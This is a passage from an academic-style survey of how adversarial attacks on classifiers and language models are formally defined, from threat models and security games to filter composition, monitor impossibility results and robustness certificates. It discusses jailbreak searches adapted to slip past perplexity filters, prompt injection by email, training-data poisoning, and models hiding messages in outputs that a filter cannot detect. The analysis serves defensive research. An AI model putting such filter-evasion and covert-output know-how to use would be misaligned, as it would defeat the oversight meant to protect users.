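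Their simplest objection is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets the example wrong anyway. This sometimes works, because every defence they surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary inputs. Many of the defences made more such mistakes than an undefended classifier, so they were easier to attack this way.

Limits on change were useful, though, because they kept the correct answer fixed. A tester who knows that a picture shows a cat can assume that a barely altered copy also shows a cat, and can mark the answer "dog" as wrong without asking anyone. When φ depends only on the result, as it roughly does for jailbreaks, the tester has no such answer to preserve, so the limit no longer serves this purpose.

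Rando and colleagues point out that some papers also let attackers fine-tune a language model or delete parts of it. This would be trivial against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. But it can be a serious attack on a chatbot, because the attacker wants the forbidden information and doesn't care whether the model loses other abilities.

They describe prompt injection as unbounded as well, although failure there does depend on the input. A tester therefore has to keep the user's request u fixed, and can do so by not letting the attacker write it. The stranger's email can then have any length and content.

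Rando and colleagues, who complain about missing limits, also say that researchers could have set artificial ones for language models, such as a fixed-length prefix, but mostly chose to study real attackers. A limit on jailbreaks should therefore either describe something real attackers can't do or be presented openly as a simplification for an experiment.

### Limits proposed instead

One alternative is to charge the attacker for each change. In a study of spam filters, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, used the cost

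a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵃ is the base message, xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered message, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If each changed word costs 1, respelling three words costs 3. A complete paraphrase may cost 100, even if it sells the same watches and a language model wrote it in a second. A cap on this cost would wrongly exclude the paraphrase.

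For jailbreaks, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit how unusual the text may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The estimated probability that token w follows token v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(v) the number of times v occurs. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

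PPL = (∏ 1 / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7), with n running from 2 to 8

If every pair had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. An attack is allowed only if its perplexity is below 38,276 in every window of the text. 99.9% of ordinary text meets this condition.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models. Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, search for strings of tokens that make the model comply, and these strings often look like gibberish. The filter stopped nearly all of the unadapted GCG and PRS attacks. When the attacks were adapted to pick only token pairs that pass the filter, PRS still succeeded 82% of the time on average, down from 89% without the filter. The three attacks designed to produce fluent text succeeded 10% to 19% of the time. An attacker who knows about the limit can therefore still use the strongest attack.

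The filter does exclude a good deal of normal language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the requests, it rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian and over half in Polish and Czech, compared with 0.3% in English. They consider the results good on average across languages. But under this threat model, somebody who gets a harmful answer just by asking in Finnish would usually not count as having jailbroken the model, even though a model trained to refuse mainly in English may be weakest in other languages. A stricter threshold excludes even more normal language. One that rejects 5% of ordinary text held the success rate of PRS to about 25% on one model.

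A limit of this kind describes real attackers only if the service actually runs such a filter. Otherwise nothing stops them from sending gibberish.

### How many attempts and how much computation

Like definitions in cryptography, the AIOracle framework allows any attacker whose algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger. This works well for encryption because engineers can lengthen a key until attacks become impractical. A particular spam filter has no key to lengthen, and the polynomial-time rule doesn't determine whether a spammer gets fifty test messages or fifty million, so someone has to set that limit separately.

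*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives competing attacks of the same type an equal number of queries to the target model. The budget represents the cost of queries and the risk that repeated suspicious requests will expose the attacker. Both are real constraints, but a query limit doesn't count work done on other models. For example, a transfer attacker can try a million messages on a substitute filter and send only one to the real filter. A query limit also wrongly excludes a patient spammer who spreads test messages over hundreds of accounts.

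A count of computation includes the work done on the substitute model. Boreiko and colleagues count the total floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) needed to produce an attack. This count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware, but capping it can make a defence look better than it is. They compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own perplexity, which is much slower to compute. On one model, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, but the median attack took about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations against their filter and 23 × 10¹⁶ against the slower one. With a cap of 10 × 10¹⁶, the slower filter would appear far more secure, even though an attacker with a few more computers would succeed just as often against it.

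Neither measure accounts for human ingenuity. According to Rando and colleagues, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts rather than automatic search. An expert may spend a week devising a prompt but use almost no computation.

The threat model should also state whether the system can change between attempts. If attackers must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues discuss this considerable advantage. Most papers on small perturbations instead make the defender commit first. Spam filtering in practice is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting, so fifty attempts spread over a year are a different test from fifty in one afternoon.

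### Whether an attack needs intent

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output that the model's developer, the system's developer, or both did not intend. This includes accidental failures, so the "adversary" can be a harmless user, whereas the discussion above assumes that somebody is attacking.

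The paper's reason is that motives are often ambiguous, which is true. The mail service's logs record what a user typed but rarely why. The paper is about complying with the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents, and a company that has to find and fix dangerous outputs has little need to know what users intended.

It is too broad as a definition of an attack, though, mainly because of the word "may". A model that picks its words partly at random has a small chance of producing an unintended output from almost any input. Nearly every message would then count as an attack, and the mail service could no longer measure how much worse its assistant performs under attack than in ordinary use.

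Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition that does require intent, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input itself can be ordinary, as it is in the test set attack. An honest person could have sent the same message, so inspecting it is not enough to decide whether it was an attack.

A formal definition can avoid guessing at motives by describing the attacker as a procedure for choosing inputs, with stated knowledge and powers. Searching for messages that make the assistant fail is then an attack, even if the searcher works for the mail service and intends to report the results. A failure that a user triggers by accident counts as part of the baseline.

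## Writing the attack as a game and computing the attacker's advantage

Cryptographers combine a threat model and a definition of failure in a security game, a short program in which the attacker is one of the subroutines. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes such a game for classifiers, with two players. The challenger sets up the system and follows fixed rules, while the attacker may do anything within stated limits. The system is secure if no attacker of a given class wins with probability much higher than some base value.

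In the standard game for encryption, the attacker writes two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who guesses which message was encrypted. A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as the probability of a right guess minus 1/2. An attacker who guesses right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01, which is small but shows that the encryption leaks some information about the message.

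The base value is easy to find here because a coin flip determines it. A spam filter makes mistakes even without an attacker, so its base value has to come from the filter itself. The AIOracle framework gets this value from a separate game.

### The game without an attacker

This first game measures completeness, the probability that the system behaves acceptably when no one interferes with its training or sees its internals. It runs as follows:

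1. The model starts out empty.
2. In each of the r training rounds, the game generates a corpus from source and trains the model on it.
3. An algorithm B, which can read source but not the model, outputs a prompt and a context.
4. INFER produces a result.
5. The game returns φ(prompt, context, result), which is 1 if the result is acceptable.

A system is p-complete if the game returns 1 with probability at least p for every B that runs in polynomial time. The randomness comes from training, B's choices and the model's sampling.

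Because of the words "at least", every system is 0-complete, and a 0.95-complete system is also 0.60-complete. So p is informative only if it is the largest value that holds. Otherwise a vendor could understate p and make attacks look weaker in the next game.

B represents ordinary use, but the definition covers every B, which is a much stricter requirement than ordinary users have. Suppose a spam filter sorts all mail correctly except for one newsletter, which it puts in the spam folder every time it is trained. If B always outputs that newsletter, the game always returns 0, so this nearly perfect filter is only 0-complete. Completeness is a worst case over inputs and averages only over the randomness in training and sampling.

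Because B can read source, it can train a copy of the system and use it for a transfer attack. The framework gives B this access because a later proof needs a B that trains models. But as a result, a step that is supposed to represent the absence of an attacker includes some quite capable attacks.

### The game with an attacker

In the full security game, an attacker A replaces B and can also intervene during training. The labels in ATK determine what A can see and change.

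1. The model starts out empty, and so do A's notes.
2. At the start of training round i, the game generates an honest corpus.
3. If ATK has `see_model` for the previous round, A gets a copy of the model as it stands.
4. A writes a corpus of its own and updates its notes.
5. If ATK has `inject_learn` for this round, A's corpus replaces the honest one. If not, the game throws A's corpus away.
6. The model trains on whichever corpus remains, and the next round begins.
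7. After the last round, A gets the finished model if ATK has `see_model` for that round. If ATK has `black_box`, A can run the model on any inputs it likes.
8. A outputs a prompt and a context.
9. If ATK lacks `inject_infer`, the game replaces A's context with an empty one.
10. INFER produces a result.
11. If φ accepts the result, the game returns 0 and A has lost.
12. If a second predicate, ψ, classes the win as trivial, the game also returns 0.
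13. Otherwise the game returns 1 and A has won.

The notes let an attacker carry information from one stage to another. For example, a spammer who clicks "not spam" on advertisements containing a rare phrase needs to remember the phrase until step 8.

The game simplifies the attacks in several ways. In step 5, A replaces either the whole corpus or none of it, whereas a spammer with fifty accounts can only add some clicks to everyone else's. In step 9, an attacker who writes only the user's message faces an assistant with no system prompt and no mail, unlike the products people use.

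The game also scores only a single fresh run in step 10, even if an attacker with black-box access has already run thousands of tests. This matters for an assistant that samples its words, but not for a spam filter that always gives the same label to the same message. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time wins with probability 0.02, even though a real attacker could resend it many times. To measure the effect of fifty attempts, the game would have to repeat step 10 fifty times and return 1 if any of the results fails.

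### Wins that don't count

Without ψ, an attacker who controls the training data could always win. The AIOracle paper gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to answer that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. The wrong answer shows only that the training worked.

Encryption games have similar rules. In one, the attacker may ask for the decryption of any encrypted message except the one they have to crack. That rule takes one line to write because a program can check whether two encrypted messages are identical.

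ψ is harder to write. It takes the trace, a record of everything that happened in the game. According to the paper, it should compare the honest corpora with the attacker's versions and look at the final prompt, context and result. The paper gives no formula, though. If the attacker can't touch the training data, ψ is always false and the problem goes away.

Suppose ψ voids a win whenever the attacker's corpus contains the final message with the wrong label. This voids the elephant example, but also the real attack in which spammers mark their own advertisement as "not spam" and then send it to everyone else. A different ψ might void a win only if the attacker changed more than 1% of the corpus. Spammers with a few hundred accounts would then count as attackers, but the 1% threshold would need justification. Two testers using different versions of ψ can reach opposite verdicts on the same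 poisoned filter, so a claim of security against poisoning means little without a stated ψ.

### The attacker's advantage

The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning the full game minus the baseline probability of failure:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

A system is ε-ATK-ψ-secure if no polynomial-time attacker with the powers in ATK has an advantage above ε. Here are two email assistants that face the same kind of attacker:

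| Completeness p | Baseline 1 − p | Attacker wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The attacker's advantage against the assistant in the second row is only a seventh as large, so a buyer who compared only advantages would choose that assistant, even though it fails more often under attack.

The subtraction is meant to isolate what the attacker's extra powers add. This is not straightforward, because completeness covers every efficient way of choosing a prompt without seeing the model, so 1 − p is the failure rate on the worst input someone could find that way, not the failure rate in ordinary use. For example, if a jailbreak from a web forum works on nearly every model, one possible B prints it. The jailbreak therefore lowers p, and its successes count as ordinary failures of the system under this framework.

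The AIOracle paper notes that the completeness game is the security game with ATK = {`inject_infer`}, apart from the flipped output. An attacker who has only this power therefore cannot have a positive advantage, provided p is the largest value that holds. The stranger who emails an instruction to the assistant without having tested it is such an attacker, so their advantage is zero or less even if they steal the user's entire correspondence.

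The baseline can be high. If a B that trains its own copy of a classifier can find inputs that fool the real one 90% of the time, the baseline is at least 0.90, and even an attacker who always wins has an advantage of at most 0.10.

In the extreme case, a spam filter that gets every message wrong has p = 0. No attacker can make it worse, so it is perfectly secure under the definition. Advantage should therefore always be reported with p, so that readers can calculate the attacker's probability of winning. That probability is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the assistant with their mail. The advantage is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much harm publishing the model's weights would do.

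*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a different baseline. It runs each task twice with the same trusted instructions, once with outside text that contains an attack and once with a harmless counterpart. The advantage is the violation rate with the attack minus the rate with the counterpart. If the email assistant forwards private mail after 40% of the malicious emails and 1% of the matched harmless ones, the advantage is 0.39, regardless of how many other models the same emails would fool. This measure seems much closer to what people mean by the effect of an attack, but it depends on the choice of harmless counterparts, whereas the AIOracle baseline doesn't depend on any sample.

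Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an ideal version of itself that carries out the same plan with the same safeguards but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks nothing to the attacker that the ideal version wouldn't also leak. This definition doesn't use failure rates. Dongol points out that it shares a weakness with the AIOracle definition. An agent whose safeguards block every action is trivially secure, so testers have to check separately that an agent can still do its job.

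### The honest user and the original message

The AIOracle attacker always writes the user's message, which fits a jailbreak but not a prompt injection in which a stranger emails an honest user. Suppose an attacker with `inject_infer` wins 40% of the time. Some of those wins may come from directly asking the assistant for a fraudulent letter, which the stranger cannot do. So 40% is an upper limit on the success rate of a stranger with the same knowledge of the model, and the actual rate could be close to zero. A game for prompt injection has to fix the honest user's request and let the attacker write only the data, as Alpay and Alpay do.

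In the AIOracle game, A also outputs whatever input suits it best instead of altering one drawn at random, so its probability of winning doesn't measure how well a filter protects a typical message. In the game that Garg and colleagues wrote for classifiers, the challenger trains the classifier, picks a fresh example x at random and gives it to the attacker, who can also query the classifier. The attacker wins by returning a slightly altered x′ that gets the wrong label. The probability of winning is then an average over the examples that the filter or classifier actually receives.

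Drawing x at random also prevents an attacker who has memorized one awkward newsletter from submitting it when the challenger has handed over a bank statement. Using the same random draw in the completeness game would therefore fix the problem of the nearly perfect filter with p = 0.

### Finding a bad input and knowing that one exists

Many papers on adversarial examples have no game and treat the attack as a maximization problem. In the notation used here, the quantity of interest is

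max Pr[φ(prompt, context, result) = 0], taken over all allowed prompts and contexts

Fenaux and Kerschbaum trace this approach to Carlini and Wagner, who described attacks as optimization, and credit Gilmer and colleagues with being among the first to present adversarial examples as a security game. Describing an attack as a game raises the questions of who moves first and whether the players meet again. Bose and colleagues later connected the optimization and game forms by treating the game as a min-max problem, in which the defender picks a model to minimize the maximum damage the attacker can then do.

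The maximum depends only on whether a bad input exists, while a game depends on whether an attacker with limited time and knowledge can find one. Garg and colleagues proved that the two can give very different results. They built a learning task with two labels and a classifier for it. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing, but a polynomial-time attacker almost never succeeds unless they can break standard cryptography.

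A simpler version of their idea uses digital signatures, short codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each example in the task comes with a signature, and the classifier reports tampering if the signature doesn't match the example. Altered examples with valid signatures exist, but only an attacker with unlimited time could find one, by trying every possible code.

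The task is artificial because real photographs don't come with digital signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a similar approach can work for practical problems such as image classification. Their result still shows that taking a maximum can make a system look much weaker than it is against any real attacker.

For the AIOracle game, the two forms differ less than they seem to, because "every efficient attacker" includes a program that just prints the worst input. If training always produced the same model, this program would reach the maximum without seeing anything, and both A and B could use it. The two forms would then give the same number, and white-box access would not help. Looking at the model helps an attacker only because training is random.

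### Combining a proposer and a filter

Definitions in this style are useful partly because they allow proofs about systems made of several parts. The AIOracle paper's main example is a "dual construction", in which a "creative" system proposes a result and a "boring" one reads the request and the proposal and answers "accept" or "reject". The user gets the proposal if the answer is "accept" and an empty result otherwise. In the mail service, the creative part could draft replies and tool calls, and the boring part could check them for harm.

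Let the proposer be p_C-complete for its own clause of φ, such as helpfulness, and the filter p_B-complete for judging the other clause, such as harmlessness. The composition theorem states that the combination is then complete and secure for both clauses together. The proof adds up the ways to fail:

1 − p ≤ (1 − p_C) + (1 − p_B)

If two parts are each 0.95-complete, their combination is at least 0.90-complete. The guarantee falls to 0.20 for two parts at 0.60, and to zero for two at 0.50. B can read source code because, in the proof, it has to test the filter on a realistic proposal, which it gets by training a copy of the proposer.

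The same addition works under attack. If no attacker has an advantage above ε_C against the proposer or above ε_B against the filter, then an attacker on the combination wins with probability at most

ε_C + ε_B + (1 − p_C) + (1 − p_B)

If both values of p are 0.95 and both values of ε are 0.05, the attacker wins at most 20% of the time. A win is trivial if it would be trivial against either part.

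The bound holds only if φ accepts an empty result whenever the filter was right to reject the proposal. To see why, consider a proposer whose replies are always helpful and always harmful, combined with a perfect filter. Neither part makes an error, so by the theorem the combination should be perfect, yet the user never gets a reply. Accepting an empty result is reasonable when the request is to write a fraudulent letter, but strange when it is to summarize the morning's mail.

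Filters can also help more than this theorem suggests. Alpay and Alpay consider a check that looks for the same violations the model might commit. Harm then occurs only if both the model and the check fail, so the probabilities multiply. If an attacker gets the assistant to propose a forbidden action 20% of the time and the check misses 5% of those proposals, the action goes ahead 1% of the time. But the 5% has to hold for the proposals the attacker induces, and a check that misses 5% of ordinary violations may miss far more of those chosen to evade it.

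Dongol proved a composition theorem for an agent and a monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call. The theorem splits the security of the whole system into separate conditions on the agent and the monitor, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the proof. In the main application, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The agent is then secure whatever plan it follows, as long as each injection triggers a single call and the times when the model obeys injections follow a schedule fixed in advance. The argument doesn't depend on how complete a filter is, because the monitor applies a fixed rule and makes no judgments.

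### Secret training data and useful models

The framework also yields a negative result about privacy. Suppose a mail service wants its filter to reveal nothing about any single message in its training data. A standard game related to differential privacy tests for this. The attacker chooses n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the nth. The challenger picks one candidate by coin flip and trains the model on it and the other n − 1 examples. The attacker then studies the model and guesses which candidate was used. As with encryption, the advantage is the probability of a right guess minus 1/2.

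The AIOracle paper proves that if no attacker has an advantage above ε in this game, a classifier with two labels has a completeness of at most

p ≤ 1/2 + nε

The paper uses pictures of cats and dogs, but the argument also works for spam. If we train a filter on n correctly labelled messages, then flip one label and train again, by assumption nobody can tell the two filters apart with an advantage above ε. The chance that the filter labels a new message correctly therefore changes by at most 2ε. Flipping all n labels, one at a time, changes it by at most 2nε in total. The argument assumes that the learning algorithm treats the two label names interchangeably, so the last filter labels messages wrongly as reliably as the first labelled them correctly. The chance of a correct label has then dropped from at least p to at most 1 − p. This drop is at least 2p − 1 and can't exceed 2nε, which gives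 the bound.

With 1,000 messages and ε = 0.0001, completeness can't exceed 0.6, which is hardly better than a coin flip. In cryptography, ε is usually far smaller than this, so a filter that met the cryptographic standard of secrecy for every training message would be useless.

The conflict is real, but its severity depends heavily on ε. With 10,000 messages, the bound allows a completeness of 1 once ε reaches 0.00005, so it rules nothing out. A mail service that accepts a small but not negligible leak per message may still get a good filter. The AIOracle paper describes secrecy for all training data as overkill. It suggests treating confidential messages differently during training, removing them beforehand, or adding a clause to φ that forbids results from revealing them. Each option requires somebody to identify the confidential messages, which is another classification task with its own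 errors.

### What filters can't do

The composition theorem assumes that a good filter exists. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that sometimes there isn't one. Their main result is about filters that read only the prompt. For any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a way of generating malicious prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter can therefore stop the attack only by blocking innocent prompts too.

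The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing, which extra machines don't speed up much. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, weaker assumptions are enough, and no polynomial-time filter works.

Of their results, the one about outputs bears on the dual construction. For every harmless language model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has access to the standard of harm.

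Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than their theorems, which show that no filter works for every model and every standard of harm. A particular assistant may still be easy to filter. But a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust can't tell from the outside whether it is one of the models on which filters fail.

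The AIOracle paper replies by translating the output theorem into its own terms. The language model becomes the proposer, the standard of harm becomes φ, and the filter keeps its role. The attacker replaces both the proposer and φ with new versions. The new proposer hides a message in an ordinary-looking result, and only the new φ can read it. The paper argues that this would contradict completeness.

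The reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A filter that can't detect the hidden message will accept results that φ rejects, so it isn't complete, and the composition theorem doesn't apply to it. The two results are therefore consistent, since one describes what follows from having a good filter and the other describes cases in which nobody can have one. A φ that depends on hidden messages is also not entirely far-fetched. If the email assistant could encode a user's password in the wording of a polite reply, and the recipient knew the code, the reply would be harmful even if it passed the filter.

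In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) found a limit on filters that extra computing time doesn't remove. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that never blocks allowed text and never lets a violation through is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic, or on programs that would do something harmful when run, is not. Amer and colleagues stress that this result sets no lower limit on the average error, so a filter for an undecidable policy may still be right nearly all the time.

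Completeness depends on the worst case, though, not the average. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, any filter that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output. Since one possible B prints that output, the filter is at most 0.5-complete, and the composition theorem guarantees at most 0.5 for the whole system, even with a perfect proposer. Capping the length of outputs removes this obstacle in principle, because an algorithm could check a finite list of forbidden texts, but the list would be far too long to write down.

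Exact enforcement is often possible at the point where a program acts. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on any specified set of actions if it sees each action before it happens and can stop it. No filter can determine from the text of every possible program whether it would eventually send the user's mail to a stranger, but a monitor can block the program when it tries to.

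## Applying the definition to classifiers

The general game yields the usual adversarial example when the challenger supplies a starting input and the attacker may move only a short distance from it. Garg and colleagues' game for classifiers includes both conditions. Let h(x) be the label that the classifier gives an input x, and c(x) the true label, so that φ returns 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The challenger draws x at random, and the attacker must return an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The attacker wins if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), or equivalently if φ returns 0 for x′.

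Here d is a distance measure and ε is the largest change allowed. In the previous section, ε stood for the limit on the attacker's advantage. The distance limit belongs to the threat model. It can't be part of φ, because φ takes only x′ as input and so can't compare it with the original input.

An attacker who finds a bad x′ whenever there is one wins with a probability called the robust risk:

robust risk = Pr[some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

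The probability is over the random draw of x. When ε = 0, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

### Why the game draws x

If the attacker could choose x, one known mistake, such as the awkward newsletter, would be enough to win every time. Requiring the attacker to start from an input that the classifier gets right doesn't help if inputs can vary continuously, as pixel brightness roughly does. If an input that the classifier gets right is gradually changed into one that it gets wrong, the classifier must make its first mistake somewhere along the way. An attacker who starts just before that point needs only a tiny change, so they can beat every imperfect classifier, however small ε is.

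When messages are drawn at random, the robust risk depends on ε. If a filter mislabels 1% of messages and another 20% lie within ε of a message it mislabels, the robust risk is 21%. This average is a useful measure of the filter's safety when a spammer has to get one particular message through. It is much less useful when any message will do, because the spammer can pick from the vulnerable 21%.

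### A filter with two features

The choice of distance also affects the result, as a very small spam filter can show. It measures two features of a message: x₁ is the amount of sales talk, and x₂ is how closely the wording resembles the reader's usual mail. The filter computes the score

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, −4) and b = 0

and labels the message "spam" if the score is positive. The message x = (1, 0.4) scores 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.4 = 1.4, so it goes to the spam folder. The spammer wants to push the score below zero by reducing the sales talk and imitating ordinary mail.

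In the maximum norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single feature. The spammer can therefore lower x₁ by ε and raise x₂ by ε at the same time, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 1.4/7 = 0.2.

The Euclidean norm measures a change by its straight-line length, so changing one feature leaves less room to change the other. The most effective change points directly opposite to w and lowers the score by 5ε, because w has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The label flips once ε exceeds 1.4/5 = 0.28.

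| Norm | Largest drop in score | Label flips beyond | Lowest score at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7ε | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| Euclidean | 5ε | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.25, the message (0.75, 0.65) is adversarial under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm. It gets past the filter, and its distance from the original is at most 0.25 in the maximum norm but about 0.35 in the Euclidean norm.

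The gap grows with the number of features. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 numbers per picture. The usual maximum-norm test lets the attacker change each number by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Changing every number by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while the usual Euclidean test allows only 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, their average robust accuracy was 53% in the maximum-norm test and 76% in the Euclidean one. The two averages cover different models, but much of the difference probably comes from the weaker attacker in the Euclidean test, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

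### Three definitions of a successful attack

The game above compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the true label of x′. Many papers compare it with something else. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three kinds:

- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier gets the altered input wrong.
- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier gives the altered input a different label from the original.
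- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the true label of the original.

Formal definitions of an adversarial attack can disagree on whether an attack exists, even when the input is a single number. Suppose the true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, and each classifier has learned its own threshold. The table shows whether an attack exists for each classifier under each definition.

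| Learned threshold | x | ε | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0.2 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes | No | No |

When an attacker moves x from 0.2 to −0.05, a perfect classifier changes its label, and the new label is correct. Only the error-region definition gives a perfect classifier a robust risk of zero. Diochnos and colleagues cite a proof that accuracy and robustness can conflict under the corrupted-instance definition.

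The classifier with a threshold of 0.1 is already wrong at 0.05 and at every point the attacker can reach from there, so the attacker cannot change its prediction.

If the classifier's threshold is −0.1, the attacker moves x to −0.05. This changes the true label to "negative", but the classifier still outputs "positive". Similarly, a thief can turn a genuine invoice into a fraud with one small edit, by replacing the account number with their own. Under both of the other definitions, a filter that wrongly labels the edited invoice "legitimate" counts as robust, while one that catches the fraud counts as vulnerable.

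The general form leads to the error-region definition because φ evaluates the result against the input the system actually received. Diochnos and colleagues also recommend this definition as the default.

In practice, the definitions often agree. If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the classifier also labels the original correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change definition agrees with them too. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for a correctly labelled photograph and changes that people can hardly see.

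Testers can then reuse the original input's label instead of judging every altered input. The standard measure described by Gilmer and colleagues compares the classifier's output with that label, so it uses the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues accept such measures as approximations but distinguish them from the definition.

They also studied a case in which the approximation is poor. Each input has 100 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and the true answer is "yes" only if every feature on a certain list is present. A standard learning algorithm starts with all 100 features on its list and removes any that is missing from a "yes" example. If the true list has 20 features, only about one input in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the algorithm keeps all 100 features. The resulting rule classifies practically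 every input as "no" and is almost always right.

Robustness here is the average number of changes an attacker needs. A random input lacks about half the features, so changing this rule's answer takes about 50 changes, which is its robustness under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the input lacks only about 10 of the 20 features on the true list. Adding those makes the correct answer "yes" while the rule still outputs "no", so the robustness is about 10 under the error-region definition, and the other two definitions overstate it by a factor of about five.

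Diochnos and colleagues proved a more general limit for inputs of this kind. For any classifier that errs on 1% of them, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n of the n features can raise the robust risk to 50%. With 10,000 features, that is about 117 changes, or just over 1% of the input. Twice as many changes can raise the risk to 99%. This is possible because, in a space with so many dimensions, even a small set of errors has many neighbours, however the errors are arranged. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs or email, so it doesn't show that robust image classifiers or spam filters are impossible.

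### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack doesn't show that a classifier is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the label stays the same for every x′ within a stated distance of x, so it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the score can change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a number K, called a Lipschitz bound, such that moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most Kr. The label then can't flip within a distance of

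certified radius = |f(x)| / K

For the small spam filter, K is 5 in the Euclidean norm, and the radius is 1.4/5 = 0.28, exactly the distance at which the attack starts to work. With more than two labels, the method compares labels in pairs and takes the smallest radius.

Neural networks are harder because K is difficult to compute. The usual bound multiplies the bounds of the individual layers, and the result can be much larger than K. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each can stretch a distance by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so K is actually 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what the true K would give. Hu and colleagues largely avoid this by building their network from operations that rotate or shift the data without stretching it.

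Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. It works with any classifier, but its guarantee is probabilistic, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is certain. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these two methods currently give the best results for input changes measured by Euclidean distance. A third family, which replaces the network's calculations with simpler approximations, now gives weaker results for such changes.

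A certificate guarantees that the prediction won't change within a given radius, but the prediction can still be wrong. The classifier with a threshold of −0.1 has a certified radius of 0.15 at x = 0.05, yet it is wrong at −0.05, which is within that radius. A classifier can also mislabel the original input and still have a certificate there. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Even a correct, certified prediction rules out errors on altered inputs only if the alterations don't change the true label.

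The guarantee also covers only changes within the stated distance. Garg and colleagues note that larger changes can fool a certified classifier without making the picture look different to a person. They suggest certifying classifiers only against attackers with limited computing power, which might allow guarantees at larger distances.

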